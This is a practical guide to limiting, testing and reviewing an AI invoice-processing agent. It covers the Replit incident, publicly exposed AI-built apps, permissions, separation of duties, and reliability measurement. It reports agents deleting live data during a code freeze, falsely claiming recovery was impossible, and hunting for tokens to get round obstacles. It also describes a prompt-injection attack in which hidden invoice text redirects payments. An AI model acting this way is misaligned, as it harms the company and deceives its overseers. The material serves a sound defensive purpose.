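
Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and according to SaaStr had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent got empty results from some database queries and ran commands that deleted the live data, which covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data. After an incident, the owner should ask the vendor's support staff about recovery rather than rely on the agent's answer.

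The app used one database for both testing and live data, and SaaStr admits its team had never considered that possibility. The freeze consisted only of messages to the agent, because Replit had no way to enforce one at the time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", The Stack reports, and began automatically separating test data from live data.

According to Replit's documentation, the agent currently cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. It can still affect live data indirectly, because when the owner publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies the agent's structural changes in the test database to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the owner's approval. But if the agent has renamed a column, Replit asks the owner to confirm the renaming and drops the column's data if the owner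 doesn't. An owner who isn't a programmer may not know how to answer.

### Apps that employees left open to the public

Employees can also expose data by publishing an AI-built app without checking who can open it, even when the AI did exactly what they asked. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by the security firm Claroc of apps built with the AI model Grok. Of 37,571 apps still online, 94.7% opened without a sign-in. Most were harmless games, calculators or landing pages, but Claroc estimated that one in ten held sensitive or internal information, and that 650 to 800 held private data. One app listed more than 3,500 hospital employees, and a timesheet app had 18 readable passwords in its code.

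An app stayed private until its creator published it. But in the paid account Claroc tested, the publishing screen had "Anyone with the link" already selected, as KIberblick's *Grok Build* (2026) also reports. Strangers could find such links because browsers' address look-ups leave records. SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok, says its employees' accounts start with "Only you" selected, yet Claroc found 24 open apps made by staff of SpaceXSI and the social network X.

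A login page is not enough either. Claroc had Grok build a customer list with Google sign-in for an invented sales team of four. Anyone with a Google account could sign in and then read, edit and delete the customers' records, because the app checked who visitors were but not whether they belonged to the team. An employee can test for this without reading code by trying to open the app from a personal account that nobody has invited.

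An earlier study by the security firm Red Access covered four other app-building services. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the study found 380,000 publicly accessible items, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land, citing WIRED, reports more than 5,000 apps with essentially no access controls, close to 2,000 of which seemed to expose private data. The totals are uncertain, but Axios verified several cases itself, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank.

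Some of the services objected that Red Access had withheld the addresses they needed to investigate, and that a public app is not a security flaw. Masad said Replit lets users choose whether an app is public. But Replit had limited private publishing to its more expensive plans until that same month, when it announced that customers on its two cheaper plans could also publish privately (Replit, 2026).

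### Instructions and permissions

Crane's and Lemkin's agents both had written instructions that should have stopped them. Such instructions, like the sentence the lead added about repairs, are only one of the inputs that affect the model's output, so they can make an action less likely but can't rule it out.

Permissions work outside the model. When the agent sends the accounting system a request to delete a record, the system checks whether the agent's account may delete records. If not, it refuses, whatever input or reasoning led to the request. Crane describes written rules for agents as "advisory, not enforcing" and argues that the systems receiving the agent's requests must enforce them.

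The difference matters even for an agent that nearly always complies. Suppose the company's rule about phoning suppliers whose bank details have changed applies to 50 invoices a month, and the agent follows it 99.9% of the time. Over a year, the agent has 600 chances to break the rule. If these are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999<sup>600</sup>, or about 45%. If the agent's account cannot pay a supplier with unconfirmed bank details, a violation requires a fault in the accounting system or a mistake in its settings.

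Crane cites one such fault from December 2025, when a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a "critical bug" in Plan Mode, a setting meant to restrict the agent to reading. Permissions are also crude. They can block every payment above $5,000 but cannot separate repairs from purchases, so the agent still needs written instructions for matters of judgement.

It isn't always obvious whether a restriction is an instruction or a permission. In OpenAI's agent builder, for example, the software turns a typed restriction on email addresses into a rule, while a similar sentence in the agent's general instructions remains text for the model. The lead can find out by signing in to a trial copy of the system with the agent's account and attempting the prohibited action by hand. If the action succeeds, only the model's compliance with the instruction keeps the agent from taking it.

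### Setting the limits, from identity to approval

The agent first needs its own account, because companies attach permissions to accounts. If it works through a team lead's account, it can do everything the lead can, including approving payments. With a separate account, the records show which entries the agent made, and the company can switch the agent off without locking out an employee. The company also needs to restrict who can run the agent, since a clerk who isn't allowed to see supplier contracts could otherwise get their contents from an agent that has access.

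The new account should start with read-only access. For the first few weeks, the agent can list its proposed account codes and payments in a spreadsheet, and staff can enter the ones they accept. The lead can then add write access one action at a time, starting with the actions that are easiest to undo. Read access should cover only what the job requires, because anything the agent can read may end up in an email or report it writes.

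Credentials should be as narrow as the account's permissions and should expire. A token that lasts an hour is useless to anyone who finds it in an old file a month later. Abdelwahab says Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens and stores none on the user's computer. An agent can also use any password it finds. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's variables and leaked live passwords. Before connecting an agent to a shared mailbox, the lead should search it for passwords that colleagues have emailed to each other.

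Caps limit the damage from actions that the agent has permission to take. The 1,000 invoices a month come to about 48 per working day. Suppose the accounting system lets the agent schedule at most 60 payments a day, of no more than $5,000 each. That still allows $300,000 in a single day. If the agent normally schedules about $60,000 a day, the lead can add a daily limit of $100,000 with little effect on ordinary work. The largest possible loss is then roughly

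daily limit × days until someone notices

or $200,000 if it takes two days. Checking the payments every day instead of every second day reduces this loss as much as halving the limit would. The system should also add up payments to the same supplier, or the agent could get around the $5,000 cap by splitting an invoice.

A trial copy of the data lets the lead see what the agent does before it works on the live data. The PocketOS agent was working in such a copy and still destroyed the live database, because it found a token that worked on both. The copy therefore needs credentials that the live systems reject. It should also have no connection to the bank, and its outgoing emails should go to an internal address. If the copy contains real suppliers' details, it needs the same protection against leaks as the live data.

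Backups help only if the agent's credentials cannot delete them. For the invoice process, a colleague in IT could save the supplier list and accounting records every night to storage under a different account. These backups could restore the records, but not money that has already left the bank. Someone should also practise restoring the backups and check how recent the restored data is. PocketOS had an older backup, but it was missing three months of bookings.

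A delay gives people time to catch mistakes. Replit keeps a removed database for seven days, and many accounting systems can hold a payment until a set date. Most invoices are due in 30 days, so holding each payment for two working days would cost the company almost nothing. The delay is useful only if someone checks the waiting payments, so the company should assign this to a named person.

A person should approve the agent's work just before the first step that the company cannot reverse. Staff can correct an account code until the books close, and sometimes afterwards, so asking them to approve every code would mostly waste their time. A bank transfer is much harder to recover, so a person should release it. The approver should see the amount, the supplier and any recent change of bank details directly from the accounting system, because the agent's summary may be wrong. Approvers may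 not check these requests carefully, which is a separate and serious problem.

The agent must not be able to give the approval itself. Crane proposes confirmation by text message or email, outside the system in which the agent works, but email would not stop an agent that can read the approver's mailbox. Prisma, which makes database software, says an older version of its tool asked for a single "y" before erasing a database. The tool now blocks its most destructive commands when it detects that an agent is sending them, until a person consents. Prisma considers even this insufficient and argues that the agent should have no way to start a catastrophic action. The company sells a product built on this idea, but the argument is sound, because any safeguard that relies on detecting agents will fail when it misses one.

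### Separation of duties

Finance departments had rules for limiting access long before they had agents. Under separation of duties, no one person controls a payment from beginning to end. One employee adds suppliers to the system, another orders goods, warehouse staff confirm the delivery, accounts payable checks the invoice, and someone else releases the money. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice to steal, and several people have a chance to catch a mistake.

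An agent with access to email, purchasing and the bank removes this protection. If it receives an invoice from a company that has never supplied anything, it could complete the job by adding the company as a supplier, creating the missing purchase order, marking the goods as delivered and sending the payment. The standard check compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice, which is useful only when different people produce them. Here all three would agree because the agent wrote the first two to match the invoice.

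This can happen without anyone intending it. A manager may connect purchasing to the agent in May to stop its repeated queries about missing orders, and a colleague may connect the bank in July to save time on transfers. Each connection seems reasonable by itself. The company should keep one list of everything the agent can do, and whoever approves a new connection should read the whole list first.

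Dividing the work between two agents with separate accounts restores part of the protection, since neither can complete a payment alone. But if both run on the same model, they may misread the same invoice in the same way, so at least one of the duties should stay with a person or a fixed rule. Small firms often have only one person to do all of this, so the owner commonly reads the bank statement as a check. That works for an agent too, as long as the agent doesn't prepare the statement.

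### Prompt injection through an invoice

Prompt injection is text in a document, email or web page that the agent treats as an instruction. It is possible because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the documents it reads as text in the same input. Developers can label the two kinds of text, and they train models to give documents less authority, but a model can still wrongly follow an instruction in a document.

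An attacker needs only the email address where suppliers send invoices. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking invoice with an extra line in white type on a white background. In it, the attacker might write that the supplier has changed banks, that the finance director has approved the change, and that the agent should update the record before paying. A clerk won't see the line, but the agent may read it. If the agent complies, this payment and every later one to that supplier will go to the attacker.

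Criminals already send people fake requests to change bank details. A clerk may fall for one, but can at least see the request and may find it odd. Colleagues who look at the page cannot see hidden text, and an attacker can send the same wording to thousands of companies that use the same agent. The agent can also fail in this way when a message is not an attack. The university agent did much the same when it followed a vice-president's recent email over the handbook's standing rule and dismissed an employee.

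Filters and better training make these attacks less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings. The company should therefore assume that an attack will eventually work and limit the damage it can do. If the agent's account cannot change bank details, the hidden line cannot redirect the payment. A fixed workflow can limit the damage further. The model reads the invoice and returns only a supplier number, an invoice number, a date and an amount, and ordinary software pays the account already on file. An attacker could still falsify the amount, but the comparison with the purchase order should catch that.

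Hidden text can also cause leaks, but only if the agent reads documents from outsiders, has access to confidential information and can send messages outside the company. Removing any one of these abilities prevents these leaks. The invoice agent has to read documents from outsiders, so the lead should restrict what else it can read and where it can write. Limiting its emails to suppliers on file would stop it from writing to strangers, but it could still send one supplier another's prices. It is safer to have the agent save its emails as drafts.

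### Limits for the invoice agent

The table applies these limits to the invented company.

| Action | Worst plausible outcome | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | The agent follows hidden instructions or finds a password | Access to this mailbox only, after staff have removed passwords from it |
| Look up orders and delivery notes | Confidential prices leak | Read-only access, with no contracts or payroll data |
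| Choose an account code | The accounts misstate the year's profit | Staff can change entries until the month closes; a person codes new equipment above $2,000 |
| Schedule a payment | The company pays twice, or pays for goods it never received | $5,000 per invoice and $100,000 a day; one payment per supplier and invoice number; two-day hold |
| Add a supplier or create an order | The company pays a supplier that doesn't exist | No access |
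| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment goes to a criminal | No access; an employee phones the supplier on the number already on file |
| Release money from the bank | The money is gone | No access; an employee outside accounts payable releases each day's payments |
| Email a supplier | Data leaks, or the agent agrees to a price | Drafts only |
| Delete records | The company loses its accounts | No access; nightly backup under another account |

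The agent has no access to four of the nine actions, the ones with the worst outcomes. It doesn't need them for its main job of reading, matching, coding and scheduling.

The limits are weakest against wrong account codes. The threshold for new equipment would have sent the $4,800 packing-machine repair to a person, because the agent had coded it as equipment. It would not catch the opposite mistake, a new $4,800 machine coded as a repair, because that entry never reaches the equipment account. The agent has permission to use both codes, so the company has to find such errors through tests and review.

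### What tight limits cost

Each limit leaves some work for staff. Suppose that 80 of the 1,000 invoices exceed $5,000, that 30 come from new suppliers or suppliers with changed bank details, and that 10 are in both groups. The agent then passes 100 invoices to staff. At six minutes each, these take 10 hours a month, compared with 100 hours when staff handled every invoice. If the cap were $1,000, perhaps 400 invoices would exceed it. With the same overlap of 10, staff would handle 420 invoices in 42 hours, and the monthly saving would fall from 90 hours to 58. These figures leave out the time staff spend releasing payments and sending drafts, and the disruption to their other work.

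Limits can also push an agent, or its users, towards a workaround. The PocketOS agent hit an obstacle and went looking for a token. An invoice agent that cannot open an order might search old emails for someone's login, or an impatient colleague might give it one. The lead can make both less likely by giving the agent an easy way to hand a case to a person, with the reason it stopped. A monthly count of these reasons shows which limits cause the most work. If half the handovers are monthly bills from the same electricity company, the lead could set a higher cap for that supplier alone.

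SaaStr recommends that agents start with minimal permissions and gain more as they prove reliable. This makes sense for caps and account codes, where the agent's past error rate helps predict its future one. Past reliability is a poor reason to let the agent change bank details or release money, because an agent that has handled 10,000 legitimate invoices correctly may still obey instructions in the first one written by an attacker.

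## Writing down the job and testing the agent on it

Permissions cannot prevent errors such as wrong account codes, so the accounts-payable lead also needs clear instructions and tests that measure how often the agent gets the right result. Both depend on what experienced staff know about invoices, most of which nobody has written down.

### From unwritten knowledge to instructions

Written procedures are short because colleagues can fill in the gaps. Nakayama, Sota and colleagues (2026), in *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents*, give the example of a rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval. Staff know which manager to ask and what to do about an expense of exactly $250, but an agent has to guess. The researchers, who work at IBM Japan, have an AI model check a procedure for five kinds of gap before they build an agent from it. The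 lead can make the same check by hand:

- Trigger: does only a new invoice start the process, or does a payment reminder start it too?
- Input: what should the agent do with an invoice that has no order number?
- Process: how large a difference between the invoice and the order is acceptable?
- Output: which fields must the agent fill in, and on what date should it schedule the payment?
- Edge cases: what happens if the accounting system is down, or the supplier sends a credit note?

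Exceptions are harder to collect because organisations usually record their rules but not the cases where following them went wrong. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, suggest pairing a case where a rule worked with a similar case where it failed, and looking for the one fact that explains the difference.

Suppose the rule is to code every bill from a machine-repair firm as maintenance. This is correct for the $4,800 packing-machine repair but wrong when the same firm charges $2,000 to install a new machine, which is part of the machine's cost. The difference is whether the company was already using the machine, so the instruction should tell the agent to look the machine up in the equipment register. The lead may later have to add a second question, about whether the work extends the machine's life. If the firm rebuilds an old machine for $30,000 and adds ten years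 to its life, the company would normally treat the work as equipment, even though it already owned the machine.

People often respond to a mistake by adding a prohibition, such as "never code this firm's bills as equipment". Li and Zhao point out that this corrects the action but not the misjudgement behind it. The agent could make the same mistake with the next repair firm, and the rule would also make it miscode the installation charge.

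The same method improves instructions about when to stop. "Send complex cases to a person" leaves the agent to decide what is complex, so Li and Zhao would name the missing fact that should make it stop. For the invoice agent, the rule could be: "If the invoice doesn't identify the machine, or the register doesn't list it, leave the code blank and ask the lead whether the machine is new." The lead can answer that question in a minute.

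Li and Zhao's paper is conceptual and reports no trial with agents, though its method builds on established ways of interviewing experts. Li and Zhao also note that staff may keep quiet about past failures if a permanent record links those failures to their names. The lead should probably collect mistakes without names.

People also find it hard to list rules from memory. It is easier to take thirty invoices that staff treated unusually and ask why. An AI model can help by proposing rules that would explain past decisions. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tested replies written using unwritten knowledge that a model had put into words. Compared with general advice, knowledge from the right field mainly made the replies more useful and did little to make them sound more caring or human. The lead still has to confirm each proposed rule, since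 a model may propose one based on a coincidence.

More specific instructions probably produce better results, but the evidence is thin. *One Step at a Time* (2026) hypothesizes that agents fail at written procedures mainly because the instructions are vague, and less because the procedures are complex. It cites results from SOP-Bench, a set of more than 2,000 tasks based on expert-written procedures, on which Claude 4 Opus succeeded at 72.4% and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 63.3%. These results show that a newer model can do worse at following procedures, but not that vagueness is the cause.

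Clarifications can also get lost when an agent is rebuilt. If someone corrects the agent directly and the company later rebuilds it to raise the $250 limit to $300, the new agent may lack the correction. Nakayama and colleagues recommend adding business rules and exceptions to the procedure itself, and keeping technical details, such as where to find a manager's address, in a separate document. They tried this on eight workflows adapted from examples on the job site Indeed. The share of rebuilt agents' behaviour that matched the hand-corrected versions rose from 12% to 58%, though they also changed how they judged a match, which may account for part of the gain. When they revised the procedures, the saved notes already covered 79.5% of the new gaps, and a person had to fill the rest.

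### Choosing the test cases

A test set is a benchmark that a company makes for its own agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because teams that wait until they have hundreds tend not to start. For the invoice agent, the first set could include cases like these:

| Kind of case | Example | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
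| Ordinary | Office supplies for $450; order and delivery note agree | Code as office supplies; pay on the due date |
| Known exception | Cleaning invoice; the site manager hasn't confirmed the hours | Hold the payment |
| Past mistake | Packing-machine repair for $4,800 | Code as maintenance |
| Opposite of the past mistake | Installation of a new machine for $2,000 | Code as equipment |
| Stop and ask | Repair invoice that doesn't identify the machine | Leave the code blank; send the lead a question |

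The opposite cases matter because the lead will adjust the instructions until the agent passes. If every difficult case in the set calls for stopping, an agent that stops at every invoice will score well. Anthropic had this problem with web search in its own product, and its team needed both questions that the model should search for and questions that it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

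Someone should also try to solve each case using only the files and permissions the agent has. This may reveal that the case is impossible, for example because the site manager confirms hours by phone and nobody records the call. If a leading model fails a task every time over many attempts, Anthropic considers the task itself probably broken.

OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) suggests reviewing 50 to 100 outputs from an early version of the agent and sorting the errors by type. It also advises adding rare but costly cases, even if the company has to invent them. One example would be an invoice with new bank details and a director's request for payment today. Experts' time is often the bottleneck, so *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes getting several permanent test cases and reference answers from each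 review session.

The right outcome should be defined by what the accounting system contains afterwards, in exact terms such as the account, amount and payment date. Anthropic advises against requiring a particular sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that the tester didn't expect. Safeguards are an exception. If the agent pays an invoice with changed bank details before anyone has phoned the supplier, it fails the case even if the new details turn out to be genuine.

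### Who decides the right answer

The people who know the work should record the right outcome for each case. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

Experts often disagree about what counts as a good answer. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people graded the same answers to business case questions, each using their own list of criteria. The lists averaged 10.7 items and differed in length by 3.6 items on average, and on one case the graders' scores ranged from 0% to 100%. An account code leaves less room for opinion than a business case, but two accountants could easily disagree about how to code the $30,000 rebuild.

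Labeling works better before discussion, because people who discuss a case first tend to agree for social reasons. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) has two experts label each case separately and quote the evidence for each label, without seeing which agent produced the work or how software graded it. A third expert settles disagreements after reading both explanations. *Thomson* (2026) describes a trial batch of mostly awkward cases, so that gaps in the guidelines show up early, and sends deadlocks to a neutral expert so that the more persistent arguer doesn't win by default. In the invented company, the lead and a senior clerk could label the cases, and the financial controller could settle disputes.

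*AgentCollabBench* (2026) discarded a task if its reviewers couldn't agree after discussion. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a company that does the same removes its hardest invoices from the test, even though it will still receive invoices like them. A disagreement usually means that a rule is missing. The controller can write the rule and label the case accordingly, or decide that the agent should stop and ask.

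A high rate of agreement can mislead when most cases are routine. If two people each approve 95% of invoices at random, they will agree on about 90%. The lead should therefore calculate agreement separately for the difficult cases.

### Running the tests without writing code

Some products for building agents now include testing. *Agent Evaluation in Microsoft Copilot Studio is now generally available* (Gilboa, 2026) describes a feature that lets the owner run a whole test set and see which cases passed, without programming. The owner can type the cases, upload them from a spreadsheet, or draw them from real conversations. The software saves a record of each run, with the date, the test set and the result for every case.

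The software can also generate up to 100 questions from the agent's documents and topics. These help check whether the agent can find what is in its files. They won't cover the phone call to the site manager, because no document mentions it.

The feature runs tests with the same tools and connections that the owner has in live operation, so testing an agent that changes records could schedule a real payment unless the lead first connects the agent to a trial copy. The feature compares the agent's response with an expected response, so it can miss an error if the agent enters the wrong account code but reports the right one. To catch such errors, the lead can export the entries from the trial copy and compare them with the labels in a spreadsheet. Microsoft warns that the tests measure correctness and performance and don't replace safety reviews.

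### Twelve measures of reliability

A single run of each case gives a success rate, which leaves out much of what the lead needs to know. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four dimensions that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. The researchers, all at Princeton University, define twelve measures. In terms of the invoice agent, they are:

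| Dimension | Measure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Does the same invoice always succeed or always fail? |
| | Types of action | Does the agent take the same kinds of steps each time? |
| | Order of actions | Does it take them in the same order? |
| | Resources | Do time and cost stay similar from run to run? |
| Robustness | Faults | Does the success rate hold up when a tool fails? |
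| | Environment | Does it hold up when date formats or field names change? |
| | Rewording | Does it hold up when someone phrases the request differently? |
| Predictability | Calibration | Is the agent right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence? |
| | Discrimination | Is it more confident about the invoices it gets right? |
| | Brier score | How far is its confidence from the actual results overall? |
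| Safety | Compliance | In what share of runs does it break no rule? |
| | Harm severity | When it breaks a rule, how bad are the consequences? |

Compliance counts broken rules even when no harm follows. In one of the paper's examples, a customer-service agent skips an identity check because the caller gives a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, but someone who guessed a reference could get in the same way.

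To measure outcome consistency, the tester runs each task several times and finds *p*, the share of runs that succeed. The score is the mean over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>

A task that always succeeds (*p* = 1) or always fails (*p* = 0) scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Two agents can each get 80% of results right but differ in consistency. The first always fails on the same 20% of invoices and succeeds on the rest. Each invoice's chance of success, *p*, is therefore either 0 or 1, so the agent's consistency is 1. The second has an 80% chance of success on every invoice, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 0.36.

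The first agent is easier to manage. Once the lead finds out which invoices it fails on, perhaps those in foreign currencies, staff can process those themselves. The second agent could make an error on any invoice. But repeating the work helps only with the second agent. If it processes each invoice five times and the lead keeps the majority result, 94% of results will be right. The clustered failures in APEX-Accounting suggest that real agents fall somewhere between the two.

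An agent that gets every invoice wrong also scores 1, so consistency doesn't measure quality. The score also depends on the number of runs. After a single run, *p* can only be 0 or 1, so every agent looks perfectly consistent. With five runs, the second agent would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36, because it would get some invoices right all five times by luck. Scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of runs.

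### How fifteen models did

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and an agent passes a task if the database ends up in the right state, for example with the correct flight changed. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

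Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers set randomness to zero where the model allowed it, so for those models the remaining variation came from technical causes such as rounding and server load. In one test, an AI model reworded each task in five ways with the same meaning, adding the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users type. In another, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout or a server error, and the agent could retry. A third test changed date formats and field names. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

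Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

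The scoring method explains part of this flatness. An agent that fails consistently gets a high score for outcome consistency, so a weak early model can start high. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds at 16.7% of tasks, yet its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than that of ten of the other fourteen agents. An agent that goes from consistently failing to often succeeding can therefore show no gain in consistency. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and several of its measures were already near their maximum. The finding is still useful to a company, since it means a more accurate new model may be no steadier than the old one.

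Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but less well with rewording. On the tracker, the agent with the best overall reliability scores 0.84 for rewording, meaning it kept about 84% of its successes when the wording changed. Rewording reduced several models' success much more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The researchers' explanation is that a customer-service agent has only a few possible actions, so it often takes the same one even if it slightly misreads the request, whereas an agent that misreads a research question can start a different search.

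The invoice agent also has few possible actions, which is encouraging, but suppliers phrase their emails in many ways. To test whether the wording affects the agent, the lead can take 20 invoices that it handles correctly, ask a colleague to rewrite the covering emails, and compare the results. Testing how the agent responds to a fault doesn't require code either. The lead can withdraw its access to purchase orders in the trial copy and see whether it stops or carries on without them.

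Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved much less, and on GAIA it sometimes got worse. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on each of 300 invoices and gets 270 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 30 errors. The researchers measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The tracker's scores range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent, with an 80% success rate, has the lowest score. A company that plans to use an agent's stated confidence to decide which outputs to review should first measure discrimination on its own cases.

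Recent models broke fewer rules in customer service, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation across all models was a wrong amount, such as an incorrect charge or refund. Ordinary software can check most amounts against the order, so the business doesn't have to rely on the invoice agent to get them right.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. The study used two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and ran each model in only one software setup per benchmark. An AI model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The choice of measures is partly subjective. Running the models with less randomness may have made agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The study excludes deliberate attacks, so a high score is not evidence that an agent would resist prompt injection.

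The researchers also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers in their test setup. The agent could open a folder with a file containing the correct answer, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers closed these routes before producing the final results. A company that tests on old invoices has a similar problem, because its accounts show how staff coded them. The trial copy should date from before those invoices arrived, and the labels should be in a file the agent cannot open.

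### Whether better models will make reliability tests unnecessary

While agents still fail, two with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how manageable their failures are, as the two with 80% do. An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, which could be an argument for waiting for more capable models. Rabanser and colleagues accept that point but consider it irrelevant in practice, because models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and developers keep giving them harder ones.

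The objection is stronger if accuracy only has to be very high. In the blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list this among the reasons they could be wrong. They estimate that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stops mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They note that extending the current trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability in about three years, but they reject that forecast because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

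That expectation is a judgement and may be too pessimistic, because the newest model in the study dates from May 2026 and scores on long office tasks have risen sharply since. But a company can only find out whether its agent has reached 99.9% by testing it, and confirming such high accuracy takes a large test.

### What 300 correct invoices prove

Suppose the lead draws 300 invoices at random from the past year, runs the agent once on each, and finds no errors. If the agent's true error rate is *p* and the errors are independent, the chance of this result is

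(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>

If *p* is 1%, the agent has a 4.9% chance of passing without an error, and a higher error rate makes that chance smaller. An error-free test therefore supports, at 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1%. At 1,000 invoices a month, that still allows about ten wrong invoices. The true number may be much lower, but this test cannot show it.

A quick approximation for the limit is 3 divided by the number of error-free cases. The exact figures are:

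| Invoices tested, all correct | Highest error rate not ruled out | Wrong invoices a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Anthropic's 20 to 50 cases are enough to find common faults, but they can't show that the error rate is low, because there are far too few of them and the lead chose them for their difficulty. The company therefore needs hand-picked cases to test for known dangers and a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

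The random sample is a weak test of rare kinds of invoice. If 2% of invoices are for new equipment, the 300 will include about six, and six correct results rule out only error rates above 39% for that group. Repeated runs don't enlarge the sample. Running 60 invoices five times each gives 300 results, but an agent that always miscodes credit notes can still pass all 300 if none of the 60 is a credit note.

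Labelling 300 invoices from scratch would take 30 hours at six minutes each. The lead can save most of this time by using the codes and payments that staff recorded, but some of those will be wrong. If 2% are wrong, a perfect agent will appear to fail on six invoices. The lead should check every mismatch by hand, along with a few dozen matches, since the agent may have repeated a mistake that staff made.

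### What can invalidate the result

The calculation assumes that future invoices resemble the sample. If the lead tests 300 clean PDFs from March, the result doesn't cover scanned invoices, the year-end rush or a supplier who joins in June. Microsoft's *Who evaluates the evaluators?* warns that narrow or unrealistic test data produces measurements that look reliable but are wrong. Drawing the sample at random from a full year helps, except with kinds of invoice that didn't appear that year. Clustering also weakens the result. If half the sample comes from three suppliers with identical layouts, it contains much less information than 300 independent invoices would.

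Tuning on the test set is an easier mistake to make. The lead runs the 300 invoices, finds four errors, adds four sentences to the instructions and runs the same invoices again. A perfect score now shows only that the agent can handle those four invoices, because the lead wrote the sentences to fit them. A version can also get a perfect score by luck. If the lead tries 20 versions that all have a true error rate of 1%, and their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will process all 300 invoices without an error. To guard against both problems, the lead can improve the instructions on one set and keep a second set unused until the end. If the lead then changes the instructions because the agent failed on the second set, the next test needs new invoices.

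A spreadsheet can check the agent's account codes, amounts and dates against the labels exactly. Written work, such as an email to a supplier about a missing delivery, needs judgement, and many companies use an AI model to grade it against written criteria. Even simple grading rules can go wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the listed answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive setup, the score was 95%.

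An AI grader may also lack the knowledge that the agent lacks. Microsoft (2026) describes this problem in models that grade code. Vague criteria such as "uses the SDK correctly" (an SDK is a software toolkit) let the grader apply its own incomplete idea of what is correct, so the criteria have to spell out the right answer. In Copilot Studio, owners can write criteria in plain language, and Microsoft's *Custom graders in Copilot Studio* advises them to include what the agent must not do and how to treat ambiguous cases. Anthropic recommends letting the grader answer "Unknown" so it doesn't have to guess.

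Microsoft's data scientists test their own graders by planting errors. The lead can do the same by taking 100 emails that experts consider good, changing a quantity or adding an unapproved payment date in 50 of them, and checking which ones the grader flags. If it flags 30 of the 50 damaged emails and one of the 50 good ones, it catches 60% of errors and raises a false alarm on 2% of good work. In a test of 300 emails with three real errors, it would catch about two and raise about six false alarms. If the lead checks every alarm and finds no real error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.7% instead of 1%, because the grader would have missed 40% of any errors. The true limit may be higher, since planted errors are often more obvious than natural ones. OpenAI recommends that experts keep auditing such graders regularly.

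The lead has to run the tests again after any change to the model, instructions or connected data, because the earlier result is no longer valid. The total number of errors is a crude guide to whether a new model is worse. An agent with a steady error rate of 1% averages three errors in 300 invoices, but it will make six or more about 8% of the time. The lead can learn more by listing the invoices that the old model got right and the new one got wrong, and running each several more times. The lead should also keep the test set outside the vendor's product, which the vendor could shut down. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could store and run such tests, to shut down on November 30, 2026.

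## Deciding which outputs a person must review

Suppose the invoice agent gets 3% of invoices wrong in tests, which would mean 30 errors in the 1,000 it handles each month. Without review, all 30 would reach the accounts or the bank. Staff could review every invoice, but a proper check means opening the order and the delivery note again. If that takes four minutes, and processing an invoice by hand takes six, reviewing all 1,000 would take 67 hours a month, about two-thirds of the 100 hours the company hoped to save.

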